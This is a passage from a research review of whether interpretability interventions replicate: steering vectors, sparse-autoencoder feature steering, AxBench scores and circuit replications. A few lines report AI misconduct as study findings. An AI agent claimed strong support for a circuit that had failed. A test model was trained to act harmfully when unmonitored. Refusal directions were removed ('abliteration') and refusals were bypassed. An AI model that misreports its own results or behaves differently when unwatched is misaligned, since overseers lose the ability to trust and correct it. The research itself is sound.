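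The published answer can also be wrong. An earlier paper labelled one component of a small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head", meaning that it draws information mainly from the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may fit better on the narrow set of sentences used in the earlier paper, but it is doubtful as a general description of the component. A scoring system that treats published labels as correct would have marked the agent down for disagreeing.

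### How single claims have come out

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) retests its own findings on two new sets of situations, with the steering vectors unchanged and three predictions fixed beforehand. One prediction was that the two vectors in a pair, built for competing ethical frameworks, would move the scores for both frameworks in the same direction. Each prediction was checked on three models with both sets of situations, and 17 of the 18 checks came out as predicted. In the other, the changes in the Llama model were too close to zero to show a direction.

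This is a careful result, but the same researchers ran the original and the repeats. The repeats confirmed a negative finding, that the vectors do not separate the frameworks, and none of the steering set-ups passed the paper's own test of usefulness. Counting this result among "successful replications" could make steering seem to work better than it does.

Whether a method replicates can also depend on how success is measured, so two teams with the same outputs could reach different conclusions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies steering meant to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge cues in the prompt. Suppose steering makes 30 of 100 answers begin to acknowledge the cue and 28 stop. Counting only the gains gives a 30% success rate, but the overall rate of acknowledgment rises by only 2 percentage points. The paper uses the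 net change because, in several cases it reports, large gains came with similarly large losses.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports SAE experiments that can be rerun in about three minutes on an ordinary processor. Some learned features almost perfectly matched the direction they were supposed to find, but changing them had no effect. The share of such features was 9% in an excellent SAE and as high as 77% in a degraded one.

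| Claim | What the researchers repeated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for competing ethical frameworks push in the same direction | The same team used the same vectors on two new sets of situations in three models (*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*) | Held in five of six comparisons; changes near zero in the other |
| Steering makes written reasoning acknowledge cues | Steering in three models, with four ways of building the vectors (*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*) | Similar losses offset large gains in several cases |
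| A feature that matches the right direction affects the output | Changing the matched features in good and poor SAEs (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*) | 9% to 77% had no effect |
| A component of Pythia-160M attends to the previous token | A different team tested 150 passages of ordinary text (Haklay and colleagues) | True in 42% of cases |
| A known circuit picks the correct name in a sentence | An AI agent designed and ran its own experiment (Bai and colleagues) | The agent's circuit failed, but it reported strong support |
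| An agent's circuit for acronyms scores 0.66 | A second agent reran the analysis on the full data (Bai and colleagues) | 0.72, better than reported |
| 16 claims from recent papers | Three AI systems tested each claim without the paper or code (Wang and colleagues) | Grades for the experiments, no count of claims that held |

Adding up the successes and failures would not produce a meaningful rate, because one row concerns a single component and another covers 16 papers. Some tests are also reproductions, while others check a claim on new material. Only the ethics study fixed its predictions beforehand and tested them on new data with the original vectors.

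Larger benchmarks do not solve the problem, because they measure different things. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench has 500 steering targets but checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following. Another benchmark covers 32 languages, and others focus on particular kinds of behaviour. A method might pass one benchmark and fail another without the two results contradicting each other.

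### Which results get repeated and published

Replicators tend to return to the same results. Haklay and colleagues' six tasks and the ten that Bai and colleagues gave their agent to replicate have three circuits in common: the name circuit, the acronym circuit and one that predicts a later year in a date range. These circuits are convenient to replicate because the models are small and other researchers have described the expected answer in detail. A new intervention on a large model is harder to check and may never get a second test.

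It is unclear whether the way results are chosen for replication makes the record look better or worse than it should. Famous results may be more reliable than average, since many people have used them. But researchers may also choose a result because they already suspect something is wrong with it. Audits like Bai and colleagues' are likely to leave out results without public code, which may be less reliable than the results they include.

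Time, computing needs and safety concerns also limit what people can repeat. Human evaluators in the Bai study spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written repository, even with a checklist. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) comes with code that recomputes every published number from saved results, but the files behind some of those results are too large to release, and regenerating the original outputs requires running the models again. The researchers also withheld many of the outputs because they came from an experiment in bypassing refusals. Safety teams most need to check interventions on dangerous behaviour, which may be among the hardest to check from public files.

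Selective publication can also skew the apparent success rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 replication attempts succeed. If researchers publish half of the successes and a fifth of the failures, readers will see 30 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 79%. If researchers instead publish a fifth of the successes and half of the failures, because failures are more newsworthy, readers will see 12 successes and 20 failures, a rate of 38%. Correcting for this bias requires knowing how many attempts went unpublished.

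Some researchers now leave a record of what they planned. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* lists all 47 of its registered designs and states which were never scored, so readers can see how many experiments lie behind the published ones. *SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of steering, registered its tests in advance and reports the ones that failed. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports negative results from interventions on a small model, judged by criteria the researchers archived before collecting data. These papers show that null results can reach the public, but researchers who register their plans are probably more careful than average, so their results may not be typical of the field.

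Conferences have started to encourage replications. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to enter a reproducibility challenge by July 2026. Entrants could strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which mattered, test the method on other models or tasks, or measure its success differently. The organisers said they welcomed negative results. They include Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who argued that SAEs steer models well when researchers select the right features.

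BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* also announced a special track for reproducing established interpretability results at its October 28 workshop, on the grounds that such work is "typically challenging to publish". The organisers' calls give themes and deadlines but no outcomes, so they add nothing to the count. Even a complete list of outcomes would cover only the papers that entrants chose to reproduce. The challenge's stated aim is to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity, which may also affect who enters and which papers they choose.

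The wider field has more experience with organised reproduction. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, by Belz, Thomson and colleagues, covers the fifth round of a series that began in 2021, in which teams reproduce evaluations of language technology. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, for years the main venue for reproducibility studies in machine learning, became an official track of a leading conference in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The track is open to studies of any machine-learning claim, including claims about steering, SAEs or unlearning.

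More studies of this kind would help researchers learn which interventions fail and why. To estimate how often they fail, researchers would have to choose the target papers at random from a defined list and publish every outcome, including abandoned attempts. Otherwise, even a hundred replications could leave the rate uncertain, because the choice of papers would affect the result.

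## Whether steering vectors work across prompts and models

Several teams have tried the same few steering methods, all from 2023, on new prompts and new models. The paper that introduced activation addition claimed that the method could change the topic or sentiment of a model's text without retraining. The paper on contrastive activation addition, the averaging method that Braun used, reported that it could raise or lower behaviours in Llama 2 such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The paper on inference-time intervention reported more truthful answers.

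Most of this early evidence was average effects on prompts similar to those used to make the vectors. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured the effect on each input separately and also changed the prompts.

### Effects on individual inputs

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of questions in two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two options, one of which showed the target behaviour. A model gives each option a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. For each question, Tan and colleagues subtracted the other option's logit from the target option's at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the differences. The slope of that line is the question's steerability.

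Suppose that on one question the target option leads by 1.0 without steering, by 1.6 at strength 1 and by 0.4 at strength −1. The slope is 0.6, so steering works as intended. On another question the lead is also 1.0 without steering, but it falls to 0.7 at strength 1 and rises to 1.3 at strength −1. That slope is −0.3, and the vector pushes the model the wrong way. The average slope across the two questions is 0.15, so a paper that reported only averages would count this vector as a success.

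In several of the 40 sets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions, which is about what a vector with no systematic effect would do by chance. Chance does not explain every case, because on some sets the slopes formed two separate clusters, sometimes with one below zero. One of the sets with two clusters covered the preference for small rewards now over large ones later.

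A steering vector that pushes the model away from the target option does not always change its answer. In the example, the target option still leads by 0.7 after steering, so the model would still choose it. The share of negative slopes therefore overstates how often a user would notice a failure, though it is the right figure for judging whether the vector represents the intended concept.

Part of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, so a plain preference for (A) or (B) should have cancelled out of the vector. Steering still worked better when the target was (B) on questions about whether a model accepts correction, and when it was (A) on questions about self-awareness. Balancing the questions keeps the letter out of the vector, but the model can still respond to the vector more strongly when the target is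 one letter than when it is the other. The letters and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation on some question sets, but most of it remained unexplained on others.

### Transfer to new prompts

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues built vectors from neutral prompts and applied them to prompts that added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. In harder cases, they built the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's prompt discouraged that behaviour, or the reverse.

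Behaviours that steered well on ordinary prompts usually steered well on the altered ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompts was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 means the behaviours came in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. The vectors were weaker on average on the altered prompts, particularly in Qwen.

This result is fairly good for steering, because a team that finds a behaviour easy to steer has reason to expect some effect under a new prompt. However, vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship was weak, but it is a drawback for safety work, where developers often want steering to make a model do something it would not otherwise do.

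Behaviours that were easier to steer in one model also tended to be easier to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on ordinary prompts and 0.59 on altered ones. Tan and colleagues built separate vectors for each model, so this is evidence that the method carries over to a second model, but it doesn't show whether a vector built for one model would work in the other.

### What predicts success

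In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the causes of the variation. This shorter paper came from the same project as Braun's thesis. The researchers tested 36 sets of questions from the same collection on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering reduced the target option's lead on about a third of the questions, as Tan and colleagues had found. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

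This is a successful but narrow replication of a discouraging result. It used the same model, layer and style of question as the earlier study. The teams also had some connection, as Braun had previously written a critical review of steering with two members of Tan's team.

Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. These differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer, told the model how to behave, or included five worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. But the vectors could point in very different directions. Even when they came from the same questions, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

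A shortage of data does not explain the failures. Vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied a lot depending on which examples were used, but different samples of 200 to 500 gave almost the same vector. Braun and colleagues used 250, so collecting more questions of the same kind would have changed very little.

Agreement among the individual examples predicted how well steering worked. Suppose two questions give activation differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average, (1, 0), is close to both. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is still (1, 0), but neither difference points mainly in that direction. Behaviours whose examples agreed, like the first pair, had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

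Braun and colleagues also tested a related measure, which was how much the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped along the line joining their averages. Steering was more reliable when they overlapped less. Researchers can compute both measures before steering anything and use them to screen out unpromising behaviours. But the evidence comes from one model and from multiple-choice questions, so another team would need to fix a cut-off and test it on other models and question formats.

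Braun takes the pattern as a sign that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction. If so, better prompts will not fix a method that adds the same vector to every input.

### Tests on up to 36 models

Two or three models are too few to show whether a method works generally. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on many more models.

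One of these, DoLa, adjusts the model's next-word probabilities without adding a vector. It favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the idea that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. The original paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama models.

Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models. On a truthfulness test, accuracy rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B, and the largest drop was from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. On a second test, which asks models to pick the factual continuation of a news text, accuracy rose in three models, stayed the same in four and fell in three, mostly by one percentage point. Only Llama 1 7B improved on both tests, and it belongs to the model family used in the original paper.

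These results use the best settings Da Silva and colleagues could find, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain them. They also found an error in how the original paper calculated its scores. On a measure that gives credit for all the correct answers to a question, the original paper reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 for Llama 1 7B. Correcting the error lowered the 0.64 to 0.52, which is still a substantial improvement but only about half as large.

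The method's central assumption also held up poorly. In most of the models examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to identify the right answer.

The other two methods, task vectors and function vectors, try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A model that reads "hot → cold" and "big → small" can infer that it should give opposites. A task vector is the model's activation at one layer after it reads such examples. Researchers substitute it for the activation on a prompt without examples. To make a function vector, researchers find the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that matter most for the task. They average each head's output across prompts with examples, sum the averages, and add the result to the activation on a prompt without examples.

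Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and task vectors on most of the same models. The 11 tasks included opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy when steered with its accuracy when given five worked examples.

| Method | Over 50% of five-example accuracy | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
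|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47% of model–task pairs | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The percentages refer to combinations of a model and a task, so they don't show what share of models gained or lost. They give some support to those who argue for better practice. With careful tuning, 52% of function vectors recovered over 90% of five-example accuracy, up from 20%. But even the best settings recovered less than half of that accuracy in about a quarter of cases, and researchers choosing settings in advance would do worse.

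Some failures followed a pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. In many models, function vectors did poorly at translating out of English. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures but found no general explanation for which ones could be steered.

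The number of attention heads needed also varied more than the original account suggested. Function vectors are supposed to work because a small group of heads carries the task. But when Mistral 7B was asked to name capital cities, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, roughly a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Someone who used the original settings would have concluded that the method did not work on this model.

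### One strength for all prompts

Nobody can retune a steering vector for every new prompt in deployment, so Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, used separate data to choose one steering strength for each method and kept it fixed. They tested whether steering produced the intended behaviour, whether the model kept its other abilities and whether the effect survived changes to the prompt.

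Their most complete comparison covers refusal, with contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention in four models. All eight combinations failed the test for producing the behaviour, which required a high score, a large enough improvement and consistent effects across questions. Accuracy on the refusal questions still rose in every case. Inference-time intervention raised it from 32% to 74% in Gemma-7B and from 74% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest gain.

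Contrastive activation addition passed the test for other abilities in all four models, while inference-time intervention failed it in all four. Methods could also differ widely in their effect on the behaviour being steered. On questions about hallucination (made-up information), those two methods raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 84% and 88%, while two others that use the main direction of variation in the activations cut it to 28%.

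Ding and colleagues tested steering on changed prompts by adding role instructions, altering the template and encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns text into seemingly meaningless strings of letters and digits. They measured the average probability that the model gave to the target option. For refusal, the role instructions and new templates changed this probability by −0.05 to +0.13, so steering mostly held up. For hallucination, the changes ranged from −0.15 to +0.02.

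Encoding the prompts in Base64 did far more damage. The average probability on the refusal questions fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, about what guessing between two options gives. But a small model that cannot read Base64 would be guessing with or without a steering vector. The robustness score divides the steered result on the encoded prompt by the steered result on the ordinary one, so a low score could mean either that steering failed or that the model could not read the question.

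Contrastive activation addition in Gemma-7B was the only combination of method and model to pass the robustness test. Its average probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, or 83% of the original score. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same method fell from 0.77 to 0.51, or 66%. Both ended up near chance, and Gemma passed only because its score started lower. The evidence that steering can break under mild rewording is therefore real but inconsistent, and much weaker than the number of failed tests suggests.

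### Different vectors with similar effects

If two teams build different vectors for the same behaviour, it may seem that one of them has made a mistake. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, they write the change in the model's output logits as

Δo ≈ αJv,

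where v and α are again the steering vector and its strength, and the matrix J describes how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. Suppose some other direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, and adding any amount of v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing.

For example, if an activation had two numbers and the model's later layers used only the first, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) would steer the model identically, although they point in very different directions. No test of the model's outputs could show which was the "true" vector.

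The algebra holds for small changes to the activations, but J differs from prompt to prompt. Two vectors are interchangeable everywhere only if the difference between them has no effect on the model's output on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath used the variation in activations to estimate how many directions have no effect on the output, but they acknowledge that they did not check whether changes along those directions leave it unchanged.

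They also tested vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector made little difference to the trait, as judged by other models. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and researchers conventionally treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

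However, adding the supposedly irrelevant direction changed the logits considerably. In Qwen, steering for formality moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding the extra direction moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the extra direction moved them farther than the steering had. In Llama, the extra movement was between 54% and 84% of the original. If these directions had no effect on the model's output, as the proof requires, the extra movement would have been close to zero.

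The experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does: vectors with different directions can have about the same effect on a measured trait while changing the output in other ways. In a further test, though, their effects on truthfulness and agreeableness differed by up to about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy measurement of those traits.

Braun and colleagues tried seven prompt types, and some of the resulting vectors were nearly at right angles to each other but performed similarly. These results are better evidence for the weaker claim. A second team therefore need not recover the original vector to replicate a result. It should compare the vectors' effects, including on prompts that neither team used to build its vector, because two vectors that seemed equivalent might behave differently there.

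### Whether steering uses the model's own computation

A steering vector could work by recreating the internal state that normally produces a behaviour, or by pushing the model towards the same answer in some other way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between the two.

The researchers began with a case where editing an activation clearly changed the values the model used in its computation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves between eight states and write down each state along the way. Partway through a series, they edited the activation for one written state so that it represented a different state, but left the text unchanged. If the model was using the edited value, it should apply the next move to the new state and get a predictable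 new result.

The edit produced the intended result in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit was not just forcing a fixed answer. The experiment also worked in Mistral-7B, with rates of 93% and 94%. This is a strong positive result, but the models had been trained to write out the state that the researchers then edited.

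Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors for turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen and for translating English into Spanish in Llama. They started with prompts whose worked examples had shuffled answers, and measured how far each intervention moved the model towards the right answer. As a reference, they copied in activations from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and every layer after it. The function vectors had 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

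But these vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the activations for correct and shuffled prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that typical length, less than 2% of the effect remained. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at that one layer also had almost no effect. The vectors' effect therefore did not come from restoring the state that the model itself reaches at that layer.

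The two models also differed in how specific the effect was. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In Qwen, three other vectors worked better than the past-tense vector, including the function vector for a different task. A random vector of the same length achieved only 18% of the reference effect, so someone who used only a random control would have concluded that Qwen's vector was specific to the past tense.

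Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, which they picked because steering worked well there. The natural state might also be spread across several tokens or layers. Still, when steering pushes activations so far outside their normal range, there is little reason to expect the same effect on unfamiliar prompts, even if it works reliably on familiar ones.

### Persona vectors and refusal

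In 2025 Chen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice and sycophancy. Later work has had mixed results. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested them on open-weight models. Some traits could be steered, and some were already part of the model's default behaviour. For others, the standard method failed to find a working vector, but one from a related version of the model could work. Combining two traits sometimes weakened them, but only when both were steerable. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds in other models.

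In a more favourable result, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that persona vectors from a public collection change sycophancy about as well as vectors built specifically for that purpose. This tests whether the persona vectors are useful outside the work that produced them. The result also fits the evidence that quite different vectors can have similar effects on one behaviour.

Researchers have also claimed that a single direction governs refusal in chat models. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports that, in two model families, versions with this direction removed refused at most 17% of a small set of sensitive requests. These versions also became more optimistic in unrelated share price forecasts, by 12 percentage points in one family and 7 in the other. Their stated confidence fell slightly in one family and rose in the other, so the results of checking one model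 for side effects may not apply to another.

### Whether newer methods remove the variance

Advocates of better methods would attribute many of these failures to outdated ways of building vectors. One alternative is to optimise a vector directly, adjusting it until the model gives a chosen response. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tried this on a model trained to choose harmful actions when nobody seemed to be monitoring it. Contrastive activation addition had failed on this kind of model because both adding and subtracting the vector led to harmful choices.

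The best optimised vector worked where the older method had failed. Adding it made the model switch to the harmful action on 93% of prompts where it normally behaved well, and subtracting it produced good behaviour on 83% of prompts where it normally did harm. Each vector came from one prompt on which the model behaved well, so the researchers did not need examples of the hidden behaviour. However, the choice of prompt introduced a new source of variation in the results, and these figures are for the best of several vectors in one model.

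In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared vectors built from different activations. They steered three models to mention a given subject, adopt a style, refuse or talk nonsense. Another model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour and was still readable. Vectors built from activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies, succeeded 48% of the time on average. Vectors built from activations averaged over finished replies succeeded 20% of the time, even though those replies visibly contained the behaviour.

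They explain this by distinguishing what a model is about to do from what it has already done. To isolate what the model is about to do, they take the activation just before the behaviour would appear and subtract the activation for the same final question and opening words without any instruction or examples. This cancels out the subject of the question. The new method raised success over ordinary contrasting prompts from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama and from 58% to 73% in Qwen.

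The average improved a lot, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 25 percentage points to 32. With another way of combining the activations, the gap shrank from 29 points to 27. Llama still failed on more than 40% of replies with either version.

Ye and colleagues' scores also can't show how often steering backfires. An unsteered model rarely mentions coffee when asked about an unrelated subject, so a vector that made coffee even less likely would look the same as one that did nothing. The scores are also biased upward because each is the best result over a range of layers and strengths. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions, reading the activations before the reply still beat averaging over finished replies, so at least that advantage does not depend on choosing the settings after seeing the results.

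Ye and colleagues' findings are hard to reconcile with those of Braun and colleagues, who also compared activations from just before an answer with activations at the answer itself but found neither clearly better. One possible reason is that Braun and colleagues scored single-letter answers, mostly at one fixed strength, while Ye and colleagues scored whole replies and searched for the best strength. Testing the newer vectors on the 36 multiple-choice behaviours would help explain why the earlier results varied. If the vectors backfired on far fewer than a third of the questions, much of the earlier variance came from poor vectors. If the share stayed about the same, Braun and colleagues' explanation that no single direction suits every input would be more likely.

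## Whether steering with sparse autoencoder features beats prompting

An SAE supplies thousands of directions in advance, most of them labeled, so an engineer could in principle look up "flattery" and turn it down. Anthropic gave the best-known demonstrations in 2024, using its Claude 3 Sonnet model. When its researchers strengthened a feature that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes another case from the same work. The researchers set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its highest natural strength and asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

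Anthropic followed these hand-picked examples with a more systematic test. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) raised and lowered 29 features to see whether steering could reduce social bias. Strengthening a feature labeled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a standard test of bias. *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, reports improvement on nine kinds of social bias with no loss of text quality, but it also mentions off-target effects. The labels didn't reliably predict what a feature would do, since changing one whose label mentioned discrimination could affect discriminatory answers in an unpredictable direction.

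The researchers also found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues object that this result does not show whether steering works, because a feature with no effect would also leave the score unchanged.

### What returned in Llama 3.1

Outsiders cannot experiment on Claude's activations, so Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 features. The basic effects replicated. A layer 18 feature for "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. Strengthening it made the model continue "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and weakening it removed coffee from a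 description of a Swedish breakfast. Some abstract features also worked, including one for regret and mourning that made the model continue cheerful openings as sad stories.

The effects depended heavily on the layer. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic and steering in late layers did little, so the middle layers were the best compromise. No single strength suited every feature. The layer 18 coffee feature worked at a strength of 2, while some others had no visible effect below 10. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at strength 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and the grammar began to fail at 8. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2.

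Some labels did not accurately describe when the features were active. One feature, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". A layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers weakened it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with "casket". Two features in other layers had the same label but behaved differently.

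Ronge and colleagues collected examples of failures but did not estimate how often steering fails. They argue, reasonably, that a few easily found failures are already a concern in a tool meant for safety, but some of their examples are stronger evidence than others. Each steering example shows one continuation, and the model's output is partly random, so almost any small disturbance might have turned baseball into soccer. Repeating the prompt many times, with a random direction of the same size as a control, would show whether the tennis feature caused the switch. The "coff" finding is stronger evidence because the researchers could read the feature's activity directly.

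### How AxBench scores steering

A user can also get a model to talk about coffee by asking it to in the prompt. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with SAE steering on two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using public SAEs for two layers of each. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from a public list of labels that a language model had written for the SAE's features, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it.

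The rival methods learned each concept from 144 short examples. GPT-4o mini wrote half of them to include the concept, and the other half were the Gemma model's ordinary responses. Difference-in-means built a steering vector from the two halves. Two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and LoReFT, trained on the responses that included the concept. LoRA learns a small change to the weights, and LoReFT learns an edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues also introduced a steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction that both detects the concept and makes the example responses more probable. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

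Each method then had to respond to ten ordinary requests per concept. For the steering methods, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five of the requests and scored it on the other five. A language model rated every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

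which is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A fluent response that is full of bridges but ignores the question might get 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. To score well, a method has to work the concept into a readable answer to the question.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
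| LoReFT fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 steering | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature steering | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting beat the SAE feature on 94.5% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Its lead was larger in the 9-billion-parameter model, which followed prompts much better than the smaller model but responded about the same to SAE steering. Fine-tuning with LoReFT matched prompting only in the smaller model. Difference-in-means, the simplest steering vector, had a modest advantage over the SAE feature, beating it on 58.7% of concepts.

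A score of 0.165 is very low on a scale that runs to 2. A method would get it if 11% of its responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Choosing concepts from an SAE's own list guarantees that a candidate feature exists, but a feature with the wrong label fails even if it steers well towards something else. For example, the "coff" feature would have to produce text about coffee to do well on this benchmark.

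Using the 144 examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept did not improve steering. The average score fell slightly, to 0.157.

### How far feature selection closes the gap

Arad and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing features for their effect on the model's output. They strengthened each feature and scored it by roughly the highest probability the model then gave to any of the 20 words that the feature most promotes. Removing features that scored below 0.01 eliminated about 60% of those they sampled from the two Gemma models.

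With a strict cut-off of 0.9, the number of favoured words per steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because it selects features that make certain words more probable and then counts those words. AxBench is a more independent check because a judge rates the concept itself. Arad and colleagues ran it on the larger Gemma model, where their strictest cut-off was 0.1.

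| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, rerun with the strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as published by Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their selected features scored two to three times as high as the published SAE results. Much of that improvement came from rerunning the original method, without selecting features. At layer 31, the rerun raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection added only another 0.083. Relative to the rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

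Arad and colleagues suggest two reasons for the discrepancy. Their rerun used different requests because Wu and colleagues had not released the ones they sampled, and a language model's ratings may be unstable. The rerun's scores were 1.5 and 2.8 times as high as the original ones, with the same method and benchmark. Arad and colleagues did not rerun prompting under the new conditions, so the remaining gap is uncertain. Taken at face value, the selected features reached 51% of prompting's score at layer 20 and 44% at layer 31.

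The same uncertainty applies to their claim that SAEs can compete with methods trained on labelled examples. At layer 31, the selected features scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401. But the unselected features reached 0.387 in the rerun, so the change of conditions could account for most of the selected features' success.

The selected scores also leave out every concept whose feature fell below the cut-off, while the prompting scores cover all 500. Arad and colleagues' rule usefully identifies features not worth using, but it doesn't supply better ones for the concepts it drops, so anyone who needs those concepts still has to write a prompt or build a vector.

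### Why discovery scores mislead

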